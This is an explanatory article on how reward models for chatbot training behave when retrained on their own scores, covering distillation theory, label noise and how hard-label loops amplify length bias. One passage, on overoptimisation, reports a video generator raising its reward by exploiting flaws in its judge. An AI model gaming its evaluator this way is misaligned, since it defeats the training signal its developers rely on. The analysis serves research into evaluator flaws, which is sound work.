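# Which flaws of a reward model survive or grow when it is distilled into itself

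## What a reward model is and how it can be trained on its own scores

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's answers in place of a human. Developers use one because training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model, so errors in the scores affect what the chatbot learns.

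A reward model can also learn from its own output. In self-distillation, the trained model, called the teacher, labels pairs of answers, and a fresh copy of the same network, called the student, trains on those labels. The method is appealing partly because the labels are nearly free and partly because students outperformed their teachers in a series of image recognition results. The worry is that the labels also contain the teacher's mistakes.

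### From pairs of answers to scores

Human raters pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and training then adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as likely as possible. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes this procedure. The network is usually a language model with a different last layer. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for instance, every reward model begins as the same fine-tuned language model, and the researchers replace the part that predicts the next word with a new part that outputs one number. A teacher and a student built this way share almost all their starting weights.

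The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A scores 1.85 and answer B scores 1.00. The gap is 0.85, so the formula gives A a 70% chance of being chosen. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.36 if the rater chose A and 1.21 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, the update narrows the gap.

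The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. As *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out, adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore changes nothing. Doubling every score leaves each verdict the same but raises a predicted preference of 70% to 85%. A test that counts correct verdicts would find no difference between the original model and the doubled one, even though the doubled one's predictions are much more confident.

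Another kind of evaluator, the judge, is a language model that compares or grades answers in words and ends with a verdict. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, trained judges that first name some criteria, then apply them, and give "A" or "B" as the last token. Not every judge writes reasons; the one in *GRAM* (2025) just predicts the label token for a pair. A judge that supplies training rewards is also called a generative reward model, and according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), judges are the most common kind. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trade-off in which scoring models take less compute to run but don't explain why one answer won. In distillation, a scoring model gives a student one number per pair to copy, while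 a judge that writes out its reasoning gives it a distribution over possible next words at every position in the text.

### Distillation, and students that beat their teachers

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match the probabilities of a large one. These probabilities are called soft labels, while hard labels record only the chosen class. In their example, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". That ratio carries information about how the classifier generalises. On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. The small network made 146 when trained the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels.

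When a teacher is nearly certain of everything, its soft labels are almost hard. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the network's raw scores by a temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities. For a reward model, this divides the gap between two responses' scores by T, so a gap of 4 gives 98% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 4. The student trains at the same temperature and returns to T = 1 afterwards, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly at T = 4 would have the teacher's original gaps and confidence. Hinton and colleagues also found it useful to include the true labels in the training loss. The mixing weight is the share of the loss that goes to the teacher's labels.

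Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, define dark knowledge as the information a soft label carries about the wrong outputs. A label over a hundred classes covers ninety-nine wrong outputs, whereas a label over two classes covers only one, whose probability is already fixed by that of the other class. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, argue that what a student learns about how its teacher generalises grows in proportion to the number of classes. They merged ten image classes into two groups and found that ordinary distillation raised a student's accuracy by 1.0 point. When the teacher had to invent five subclasses within each group and the student matched those, the gain was 2.3 points. A pairwise reward model chooses between only two answers, so its soft labels carry little of this information. They record how close each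 decision was, but not the reasons for it.

Furlanello and colleagues trained students of the same size and design as their teachers and, surprisingly, some did better. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, one network's error fell from 17.69% to 16.69%. But on the ten-class version, CIFAR-10, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. Some of the gain had little to do with dark knowledge. When the researchers discarded the soft labels and used only the teacher's confidence to decide how heavily to weight each original label, the same network's error still fell to 17.42%. In their small language models, self-distillation worked only when they mixed in the original labels, so the image results may not carry over to text.

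Each of those students also started from a new random seed, so it could differ from its teacher by chance as well as because of distillation. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging successive generations of such students did worse than averaging networks trained separately from scratch. Any claim that a student improved because of its teacher therefore needs an independent control, meaning a model with the student's architecture and data, trained on the original labels without the teacher.

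### Three ways to distil a reward model into itself

Most distillation of reward models uses a stronger outside teacher, which supplies the new information. *RM-Distiller* (2026), for example, uses a large language model. In self-distillation, it is less clear what the student could learn that the teacher had not already learned.

The simplest method trains the student on the same pairs as the teacher, using the teacher's probabilities as soft labels. If t is the teacher's probability that response A beats response B and P is the student's, the loss is −t·log P − (1 − t)·log(1 − P), which is lowest when P equals t. Suppose the human chose B but the teacher gives A 70%. The student's target for A is then 70%, and the human's choice no longer appears in the loss. If the loss instead weights the human label and the teacher's probability equally, with the temperature T set to 1, the effective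 target for A is 35%.

Retraining adds no new human judgement, but the teacher's 70% reflects all the other pairs it trained on, so retraining can remove the effect of a stray mislabelled pair. This depends on where the student starts. When the mixing weight is one, a student that starts from the teacher's finished weights already matches every label and has nothing to learn. *CREAM* (2024), a study of language models that grade their own answers, argues more broadly that distilling rewards from the same single model can hardly improve it. The image results suggest this is too strong as a general rule, though it may be about right for reward models.

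Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the nearest experiment in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*. They trained 60 reward models and compared soft labels with hard ones on the same pairs. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, soft labels shrank the average score gap to about 90% of its hard-label size, and shuffling the same soft labels among different pairs shrank it to 82%. Which pair gets which label therefore affects the score gap, even when accuracy hardly changes. But the soft labels came from a separate, simpler model that had not trained on the pairs it labelled. In self-distillation, the teacher has already trained on the human's answer to each pair, so its soft labels may partly repeat that answer.

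Another method puts hard labels on new pairs. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one-sixteenth of a preference dataset, had it label the rest, kept only the labels with at least 80% confidence, and repeated the process. The model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with an agreed winner, rose from 68.8 to 84.2. Training on all the human labels gave 86.2.

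In this case, the student learns from prompts and answers that the teacher had never trained on. The confidence filter also contributes by selecting which of the teacher's judgements to use. According to He and colleagues, the final model would perform the same as the initial one without it. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) instead samples 64 answers to a prompt and pairs the teacher's best and worst. This raised accuracy by up to about 2.3 points, whereas earlier work had found a gain of roughly one point from doubling the training data. The teacher in *West-of-N* compares pairs while the student scores single answers, so the two are not strictly identical. *PerSPL* (2026) reinitialises the student at random in each round, and *ConsistRM* (2026) builds the labels from a judge's agreement with its own earlier verdicts. None of these methods adds human judgements of the new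 pairs.

The remaining recipe can include human opinion. The teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt contains extra text. Hong and colleagues use an annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of a choice. The student writes its judgement without seeing that explanation, and at each token training moves its next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) does the same for problem-solving, with a reference solution as the extra text. How much this helps is disputed. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced two such methods and found the gains on reasoning tasks weaker than they appear.

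### Four flaws and what can become of them

Errors from noisy labels are the most familiar flaw. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* notes that typical datasets store only the majority decision, so if three of five annotators prefer answer A, the pair enters training as a clear win for A. With five other annotators, the recorded winner might have been B. Self-training can add more noise, and *GRAM-R²* (2025), which retrains a judge on its own labels, describes the spread of errors from one round to the next as a principal challenge.

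An evaluator's confidence can be wrong separately from its verdicts. An evaluator is calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested their own company's evaluator on mathematics problems that the model being trained mostly failed. The evaluator, which they had calibrated beforehand on other models' answers, gave the answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but 17% were correct.

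A shortcut feature is a property that correlates with good answers in the training data but doesn't make an answer good. Length is a common example. *InfAlign* (2024) creates a cleaner one by adding the word "Sure" to the start of the preferred answers in a helpfulness dataset, then tests reward models on pairs where the rejected answer starts with "Sure" instead. A model that has learned to reward "Sure" is less accurate on these pairs, and the size of the drop measures how much it relies on the word.

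Exploiting a reward model requires an optimiser that searches for high scores. In *World Model Self-Distillation* (2026), a video generator was trained against a judge that takes images as input, and it could raise its reward by making objects appear or vanish with no physical cause. That judge is not a text reward model, but the same pattern applies generally. Overoptimisation is the point at which pushing the score up stops improving answers or makes them worse.

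Whether a student keeps these flaws depends partly on how closely it copies its teacher. Fidelity is how closely the student matches the teacher's outputs, right or wrong, while faithfulness is how closely it matches the human judgement that the reward model stands in for. The two can differ considerably. If a teacher is right on 80% of pairs and the student agrees with it on 90%, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on whether the disagreements fall on the teacher's correct verdicts or on its mistakes.

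Distilled students normally don't copy their teachers exactly. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students departed systematically from their teachers' probabilities across more than 20 image and text settings, even when they had the capacity to match them exactly. Students that deviate in this way can still outperform their teachers. A student can also pick up habits that the labels don't state explicitly. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained an image classifier to ignore changes of colour and distilled it into a smaller one without showing the student any recoloured pictures. The student classified a picture and its recoloured version the same way 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for an independent control. This habit is useful, but nothing in the method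 prevents harmful habits from transferring too.

A reward model distilled into itself may become more confident, ranking answers much as before but with wider gaps between their scores. It may become more exploitable, with more high-scoring bad answers for an optimiser to find. It may also track human judgement more closely. These outcomes can overlap, since the distilled model could track human judgement better on ordinary answers and still fail worse on answers built to score well.

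Few studies test reward models directly, and they mostly report accuracy, which reveals little about the other flaws. The rest of the evidence has to come from other kinds of models. Distillation theory gives exact results, but for models much simpler than a language model. Most of the controlled experiments use image and text classifiers, often with many classes and random starting weights, whereas a reward model has two outcomes and starts from pretrained weights. Language-model judges are more similar to reward models, though many of them have a written argument to copy as well as a verdict. Classifiers also have an advantage over reward models because their inputs can have a correct label, such as "truck" for a photograph of a truck. When annotators split three to two over which of two answers is better, there may be no correct label beyond the split itself.

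## Why retraining removes random errors but keeps systematic ones

A reward model retrained only on its own scores receives no new human judgement, so any improvement must come from what the retrained model, or student, leaves out. This can be calculated exactly for ridge regression, a simple linear model. The student loses most of what the original learned from features that vary little from one answer to the next. This removes much of the random error in the labels, but it can also remove real signs of quality, while a preference that all the raters share can survive almost unchanged.

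### Shrinkage in ridge regression

Ridge regression predicts a label from a weighted sum of features and adds a penalty for large weights. To use it as a miniature reward model, let x be the difference between two answers on one feature, such as length, and let y be how strongly a rater preferred the first answer. The model predicts a score gap of w·x. Assume that x averages zero and has variance s, and that the ratings follow y = a·x plus noise, so a is the weight the raters gave to the feature. With enough pairs to average the noise away, the teacher's w is the one that minimises

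s(a − w)² + L·w²

The first term is the squared error that a wrong weight causes, and the second is the penalty, whose size L the developer chooses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = a · s/(s + L)

The teacher keeps a fraction s/(s + L) of the weight that raters give a feature, where s measures how much the feature varies and L is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The fraction is close to one when the feature varies a lot, because a wrong weight would then greatly reduce accuracy. If the feature varies little, the penalty pulls the weight close to zero.

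The student trains on the teacher's outputs, so its labels are w·x instead of a·x. Repeating the calculation with w in place of a gives a student weight of a·(s/(s + L))². When features are uncorrelated, this holds for each feature separately.

Suppose L = 1 and raters give equal weight to two features: an answer's length and whether it includes a factual check. Answers differ much more in length, so s = 9 for length and s = 1 for the factual check.

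| Model | Weight on length | Weight on factual check | Length relative to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Student | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.24 |
| Student of the student | 0.73 | 0.125 | 5.83 |
| Teacher with L = 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |

Both weights fall, so score gaps narrow and the student should be less confident than its teacher. But length now counts for more relative to the factual check, which can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the raters cared three times as much about the check, and one answer were a unit longer while the other were a unit better checked. The teacher would give 1.5 points for the check and 0.90 for the length. The student would give 0.75 and 0.81, and so would score the longer answer higher.

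The last row shows that retraining is similar, but not equivalent, to using a larger penalty. Both methods can cut the weight on the check to 0.25, but retraining preserves more of the weight on length. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved the general result for a much wider class of functions. They found that when the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, each repeated round restricts it to a narrower range of functions. In the example, every further round multiplies the two weights by 0.9 and 0.5 again, so both shrink toward zero.

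### Rare shortcuts and entangled ones

The same calculation applies whichever feature is the shortcut. Suppose the common feature is relevance, meaning whether the answer addresses the question, and the rare one is a stock opening phrase that raters happen to like. Retraining then cuts the weight on the phrase from 0.50 to 0.25 but the weight on relevance only from 0.90 to 0.81, so the phrase's weight relative to relevance falls from 0.56 to 0.31. Retraining weakens the shortcut here because it shrinks the rare feature's weight more, which is also why it strengthened length earlier.

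Real features are also correlated, so the fractions apply to combinations of features. Suppose length and thoroughness each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The data then have a variance of 1.8 along the direction of their sum and 0.2 along the direction of their difference. With L = 1, the teacher keeps 64% of the signal along the sum but 17% along the difference, which is the only direction that distinguishes a long answer from a thorough one.

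If the raters reward only thoroughness, with a weight of 1, the teacher's weights are 0.40 for thoroughness and 0.24 for length, and the student's are 0.22 and 0.19. The student's weight for length is nearly as large as its weight for thoroughness, although no rater rewarded length. This may be the more realistic danger for reward models, since length often accompanies useful detail.

### Noise in single labels and tastes that all raters share

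With a limited number of labels, random errors also shift the weights, and they shift the weight on a rare feature more because the data contain less evidence about it. In the first example, if noise would typically shift an unpenalised weight on length by 0.2, it would shift the one on the factual check by 0.6, because the factual check has a ninth of the variance, which makes the error three times as large. The penalty reduces these shifts by the same fractions as the signal, to 0.18 and 0.30 in the teacher and 0.16 and 0.15 in the student. Measured by the sum of the squared shifts, the student's weights contain 60% less noise than the teacher's.

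Retraining shrinks signal and noise by the same factor along any single direction, so the student's ratio of signal to noise is no better than the teacher's. Retraining helps when the directions it shrinks most contain mainly noise. For example, if the raters are indifferent to the factual check, its correct weight is zero, and the expected squared error in the two weights falls from 0.13 for the teacher to 0.085 for the student. If the raters give the factual check a weight of 1, the error rises from 0.38 to 0.65, even though the labels are equally noisy.

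A shared preference for length behaves differently. Imagine that length has no bearing on quality but every rater gives it a weight of 1. The student's weight is 0.81, plus or minus 0.16. With a hundred times as many labels, the chance error falls to 0.016 and the 0.81 doesn't move. The labels contain nothing that distinguishes this taste from a legitimate one, so training treats it as signal. (If half the raters favoured long answers and the other half favoured short ones equally strongly, their tastes would cancel like any other noise.)

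Whether an error is random or systematic only roughly predicts whether it survives. A systematic error in a rare direction can fade, as the stock phrase error did, and random errors that happen to correlate with length mostly persist.

### How much weight the teacher's labels should get

Mixing the original human labels back in slows the drift towards length but doesn't stop it. If the teacher keeps a fraction f of the signal along some direction and its labels get weight m in the mixture, the student keeps f·(1 − m(1 − f)). This equals f when m = 0 and f² when m = 1. With an even mixture in the first example, the student keeps 0.855 of the length signal and 0.375 of the factual-check signal, so the ratio rises to 2.28, compared with 3.24 without the original labels.

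*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) works out the trade-off for linear regression. As m rises from 0 to 1, the error due to label noise falls and the error due to shrinkage rises. The best m grows with the noise and exceeds 1 when the noise is heavy enough. In the case above where the raters are indifferent to the second feature, the best m is about 1.27, which puts a weight of −0.27 on the original labels. The negative weight helps because the teacher's outputs still contain a reduced copy of the labels' noise, and subtracting the labels cancels some of it.

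Das and Sanghavi also tested this on classifiers that add one trainable layer to a frozen pretrained network. On several datasets with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted, mixing weights above 1 did better than any weight of 1 or less. A student that used only the teacher's labels gained nothing when the original labels were clean, and gained more as the corruption increased.

What if the teacher's penalty is already too large? Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, derived a closed form for the best mixing weight:

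m* = −(L/2) · R′(L)/D(L)

R′(L) is the slope of the teacher's test error as the penalty L increases. D(L) is the average squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained only on the teacher's outputs. The sign of the best m follows from the shrinkage formula, because mixing in a little of that student changes every weight in the same direction as a small increase in L. The best m is therefore positive if a larger penalty would reduce the error, and negative if the teacher is over-regularised, meaning its penalty is already too large.

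The factual check with a true weight of 1 is an over-regularised case. Applying the same algebra to the error in the weights gives a slope of 0.17 and a D of 0.093, so the best m is about −0.92. The student's target is then 1.92 times the original label minus 0.92 times the teacher's output, which restores some of the weight that the penalty removed. The error falls from 0.38 to 0.30, whereas training on the teacher's outputs alone (m = 1) raised it to 0.65. A developer who sets m to 1 in effect assumes that the teacher's penalty is too small.

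The theorem guarantees an improvement at every penalty where the slope isn't zero, provided that the developer finds the right m. At the teacher's best penalty, the slope is zero and the gain disappears. Much of the benefit of self-distillation therefore comes from correcting a badly chosen penalty. Self-distillation sometimes does more, since on two of the four real datasets that Dang and colleagues examined, the best distilled student beat the best teacher that any penalty could produce.

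### From regression to yes-or-no labels

A Bradley-Terry reward model with fixed features is a logistic regression on the differences between two answers, so results for logistic regression describe it more closely. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) analyses a teacher that labels fresh inputs and gets a fixed share wrong. In this setting, all inputs within a class are equally similar to one another and unrelated to inputs in the other class.

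The student effectively averages the labels of similar inputs. If seven of ten similar pairs of answers are labelled correctly, the average favours the correct verdict, which can fix the other three but also makes the student less sure of the seven. If six of the ten are wrong, averaging spreads the error to all ten. According to the theorems, however, the penalty prevents the student from correcting any mistakes when the share of wrong labels is below half but above a certain threshold. Above half, the student's accuracy tends to zero as the data grow, and so does the accuracy of a second student trained on the first student's outputs.

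A mixing weight outside the usual range can repair even these failures in theory. For any error rate below half, some mixture of the teacher's and student's predictions approaches perfect accuracy. Above half, the same holds for a mixture of the first and second students with a weight greater than 1. But Dang and colleagues also proved that nobody can find the best weight from the models' predictions alone. In their regression argument, the best weight is 0 if the truth equals the teacher's prediction plus noise and 1 if it equals the student's prediction plus noise, but the teacher and student are identical in both cases. Finding the best weight therefore requires correct labels, although a small set is enough.

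In their test on CIFAR-100 photographs with 20% of the labels corrupted, the student outperformed the teacher when the regularisation penalty was low but did much worse when it was higher. At a penalty of 0.01, the teacher scored 54.0% and the student 57.3%. At 0.1, the teacher reached its best score, 57.7%, but the student fell to 47.3%. At 1, the teacher scored 35.9% and the student 2.3%.

Those theorems assume two cleanly separate classes, which probably doesn't describe human preferences. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) lets the classes overlap, so even a good teacher makes mistakes. With no label noise to remove, soft labels from a linear teacher improved the student by less than 0.4 percentage points. In the noisy settings, most of the benefit came from correcting labels, and too many rounds of retraining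 made the student worse. The small gain from soft labels fits the earlier observation that two-way labels can carry little dark knowledge.

### Training that stops early

Developers rarely train a neural network until its weights settle, and stopping early has an effect similar to a penalty. Nagarajan and colleagues proved this for linear regression trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps from zero. After training for a time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−s·t) of the signal along a direction, where s now measures that direction's total strength in the data. The student's fraction is the product of two such terms, one for the teacher's training and one for its own. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that when teacher and student have learned the same fraction along a strong direction, the student has always learned less along a weaker one.

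Suppose the strong and weak directions have strengths of 9 and 1, and a teacher eventually learns 99% of the signal along the strong direction. When the teacher has learned 90% of that signal, it has learned 23% of the signal along the weak direction. When its student has learned 90% of the strong signal, the student has learned only 9% of the weak signal.

The researchers connected this to noise by mislabelling some CIFAR-100 photographs. Earlier work had found that mislabelled examples depend on weak directions, and the teacher indeed gave the wrong labels low confidence. The student fitted them even less and scored about 3% better than the teacher. But retraining hurt when the teacher had fitted only half of its training data. In that case, switching the student to the original labels midway through training helped. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that such a teacher hasn't fully learned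 some important directions, and that the student shrinks them further.

That warning may well apply to reward models, which are often trained on their data only once. The comparison isn't exact, because a reward model would have to memorise noise to fit every label in a dataset where people often disagree.

Without a penalty or early stopping, the shrinkage disappears. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) proved that, for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, a student trained on a teacher's outputs converges to the same weights as one trained directly on the labels. Distillation only makes the training steps less noisy, so the student converges faster. In their setting the teacher sees more features than the student, but the conclusion also holds when the two are identical. Whether retraining shrinks anything in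 a reward model therefore depends on ordinary training choices, such as the number of steps, that papers on distillation may barely discuss.

### What noisy labels do to real reward models

Experiments with deliberately corrupted preference data show what a teacher passes on before any retraining. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages overstate how much the models learned, because guessing gets half of all pairs right. If peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. Still, most of the models clearly learned despite the noise.

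Suppose raters would choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time. If someone randomly flips 30% of the labels, A wins in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. A model that learns this perfectly still picks A, but under the Bradley-Terry formula its score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.32. Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the noise increased. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, this improved calibration because the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

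A student that copies the 58% won't recover the original 70%, because the flips shift probabilities towards 50% across the examples, and the student learns this shift as it would any other signal.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers with up to half the labels swapped. For the smaller of two architectures, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%. The gaps between scores shrank much faster. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap in this model, while the same reduction took 33% in a model with 2 billion parameters. With 10% swapped, the small model reversed 11% of the verdicts it gave when trained on clean labels, but accuracy fell little because the changes for better and worse nearly cancelled out.

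*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which uses ratings with several levels, reports similarly gradual damage. Average RewardBench accuracy was 0.843 with clean labels and 0.757 with half the labels made arbitrary. This corruption is milder than swapping half the labels, because an arbitrary label can still be right by chance.

Real label errors may not be spread so evenly. Wu asked 50 people to choose between answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. They did not object to 91% of these switches. In a related test, language-model judges were more likely to accept a switch when their first preference was weak, which suggests that errors may be more common when the choice is close.

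When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small model reversed 40% of its verdicts, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed only 23%. The first result resembles the earlier case in which most neighbouring labels are wrong. The second fits that explanation less well, because those labels were just as consistently wrong, so it must also matter which pairs are mislabelled.

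The scores' correlation with length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. This is roughly what we would expect from shrinkage if noise obscured subtler signs of quality first. But when half the labels were swapped, and so contained no preference for anything, the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The linear theory doesn't explain this result, because the expected weight on length in ridge regression would be zero.

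### Fixed features and fine-tuned language models

The leftover preference may come from the pretrained network. Ridge regression pulls every weight towards zero, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from pretrained weights, and short training keeps it near them. The calculation can be adapted by penalizing distance from b, the starting weight on a feature, instead of distance from zero. If the teacher closes a fraction f of the distance between b and the raters' weight a, its weight is b + f(a − b). A student that also starts from b ends at b + f²(a − b).

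Suppose the pretrained model favours a confident tone with a weight of 0.4, the raters give tone no weight, and f is 0.5. Training reduces the teacher's weight to 0.2, but the student starts from the pretrained weights again and ends at 0.3, so part of the flaw that the human labels had corrected returns. A student that started from the teacher's finished weights would stay at 0.2. These numbers extend the ridge arithmetic and are not a forecast for a real model. A reward model's output layer is usually new, so the pretrained network supplies features that make some preferences easy to learn, which is only loosely like supplying a ready-made weight on tone.

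Those features also change during fine-tuning. The theory treats the variance s of each direction as fixed, but a language model can learn to represent factual accuracy more strongly as it trains, so a direction that starts with low variance in the teacher might end with high variance. A student that starts again from the pretrained weights has to relearn that representation from the teacher's scores. Linear theory cannot predict how much of it the student will recover, or whether the student will learn length faster.

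## What happens when a reward model learns from its own hard verdicts

Soft labels show how close each decision was, but many practical methods keep only the verdict. The teacher picks the better answer, A or B, in each new pair, the developer drops low-confidence labels, and a student trains on the rest, usually with the original human labels. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. This loop can greatly raise benchmark accuracy, but it can also turn a slight preference into a firm one.

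### How a slight preference becomes a rule

Suppose a teacher compares two equally good answers and gives the longer one a 60% chance of winning. The right figure is 50%, so the teacher has a mild length bias. Longer answers also win more often in real preference data. *RRM* (2024), a study of reward model training, found that around 60% of the preferred answers in its original training data were the longer ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a rule favouring length agrees with about 57% of human choices in two other datasets. Some of those longer answers were presumably better, so not all of this preference for length is bias.

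A soft label keeps the teacher's 60% as the student's target. If the developer instead draws each label at random from the teacher's probabilities, the longer answer wins about 60 of every 100 such pairs, and a student that fits those labels also learns 60%. A hard label always marks the likelier winner, so the longer answer wins all 100 pairs and the student's target becomes 100%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Hard labels train the student toward 100%, which no finite gap gives, so the gap keeps widening for as long as training continues. This happens even if the student starts from the teacher's finished weights, where it would have nothing to learn from soft labels. Human labels limit the effect. If half the labels on such pairs are hard labels and the other half come from people who choose the longer answer 60% of the time, the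 student learns an 80% preference for the longer answer.

A model's own predictions can also make labels less extreme. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) note that human labels are hard too. In their example, answer 1 is truly one point better than answers 2 and 3, but raters compare it with answer 2 a thousand times and with answer 3 only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring answer 3, and if it does, a model that fits it perfectly puts answer 3 infinitely far ahead. Their method moves the labels towards the model's predictions after each pass through the data, so the label on a rare pair softens before the model has learned much from it. They report better results than with ordinary training.

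### What a confidence threshold keeps

A threshold of 80% drops the pair of equally good answers, since the teacher is only 60% confident. But other pairs pass more easily when the better answer is longer. A pair needs a score gap of at least 1.39 to pass, and the length bias adds 0.41 to the gap when the better answer is longer and subtracts 0.41 when it is shorter. The better answer therefore needs a true lead of 0.98 points if it is longer and 1.79 if it is shorter.

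The table shows the share of labels that favour the longer answer, assuming that true quality gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point and that length is unrelated to quality. Under these assumptions, the longer answer should win half the time.

| Labels | Equally good answers | Answers of varying quality |
|---|---|---|
| Soft or sampled | 60% | 58% |
| All hard labels | 100% | 66% |
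| Hard labels with at least 80% confidence | None kept | 82% |

The threshold keeps only a fifth of the pairs of varying quality. Every label it keeps is correct, because the length bonus is too small to lift a worse answer over the threshold, but 82% of those labels favour the longer answer. A student that could judge quality as well as its teacher might still learn the right balance between quality and length, but one that found length easier to learn could get 82% of its labels right by always picking the longer answer.

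Real reward models may be more skewed than this example. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between a reward model's scores and answer length in three datasets. If scores follow length that closely, the pairs a threshold keeps for their large score gaps will often have large length gaps too. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) shows this in a related method that uses a language model's own probabilities as the reward. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. A length penalty changed the average difference to −21 characters.

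The threshold can also become less protective from one round to the next. If retraining widened every score gap by a factor of 3.4, the teacher's confidence in the longer of two equally good answers would rise from 60% to 80%. The pair would then pass the threshold, and the longer answer would be labeled the certain winner.

### When feedback amplifies a bias

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out when this kind of loop stays stable. In their example, two-thirds of the female healthcare workers photographed in a dataset are nurses and one-third are doctors, but the pictures don't show which is which. A classifier that always chooses the most likely label tags every new photograph "nurse". One that assigns "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time is wrong more often, in 44% of cases instead of 33%, but it preserves the proportions in the next dataset. A classifier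 that is more accurate on single examples can therefore make the loop less stable.

Their condition for stability is that a model's outputs have about the same bias as the data it trained on. Suppose training adds at most δ to the bias, and each round adds m new human-labelled examples and k model-labelled ones. The bias then never moves further from its original human level than

δ · (m + k)/m

The limit is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80%. With no new human labels, m is zero and the formula sets no limit. Self-training of reward models usually adds no new human labels, although developers often reuse the old ones in every round.

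A model can sometimes train on its own most likely labels without becoming much more biased. Taori and Hashimoto retrained an image classifier on a growing collection of computer-generated pictures, half of which showed dogs. Even when the classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly tend to reproduce the proportions of labels in that data, even when they always choose the most likely label. A model that labelled the gender of people in pictures of various activities was much less stable. In activities where 70% of the people in the data were women, the model initially predicted women 90% of the time, and 97% after 16 rounds of retraining. It still reached 95% when humans labelled half of the new pictures.

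The researchers saw the same contrast in text. They had a small language model write new training passages, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetition. The average count rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds when the model searched for the most likely wording, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled words at random. Training the model five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data, cut the final average with search from 5.7 to 0.8.

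Reward models that give hard labels probably belong with the less stable cases. As Zhu and colleagues note, a second pass through the data can make reward models worse on new pairs, so developers are unlikely to train them long enough to reproduce the data's proportions. The comparison is closest for pairs that the model scores almost equally, because when one answer is plainly better, the most likely label is also the right one.

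### Higher averages and a worse subset

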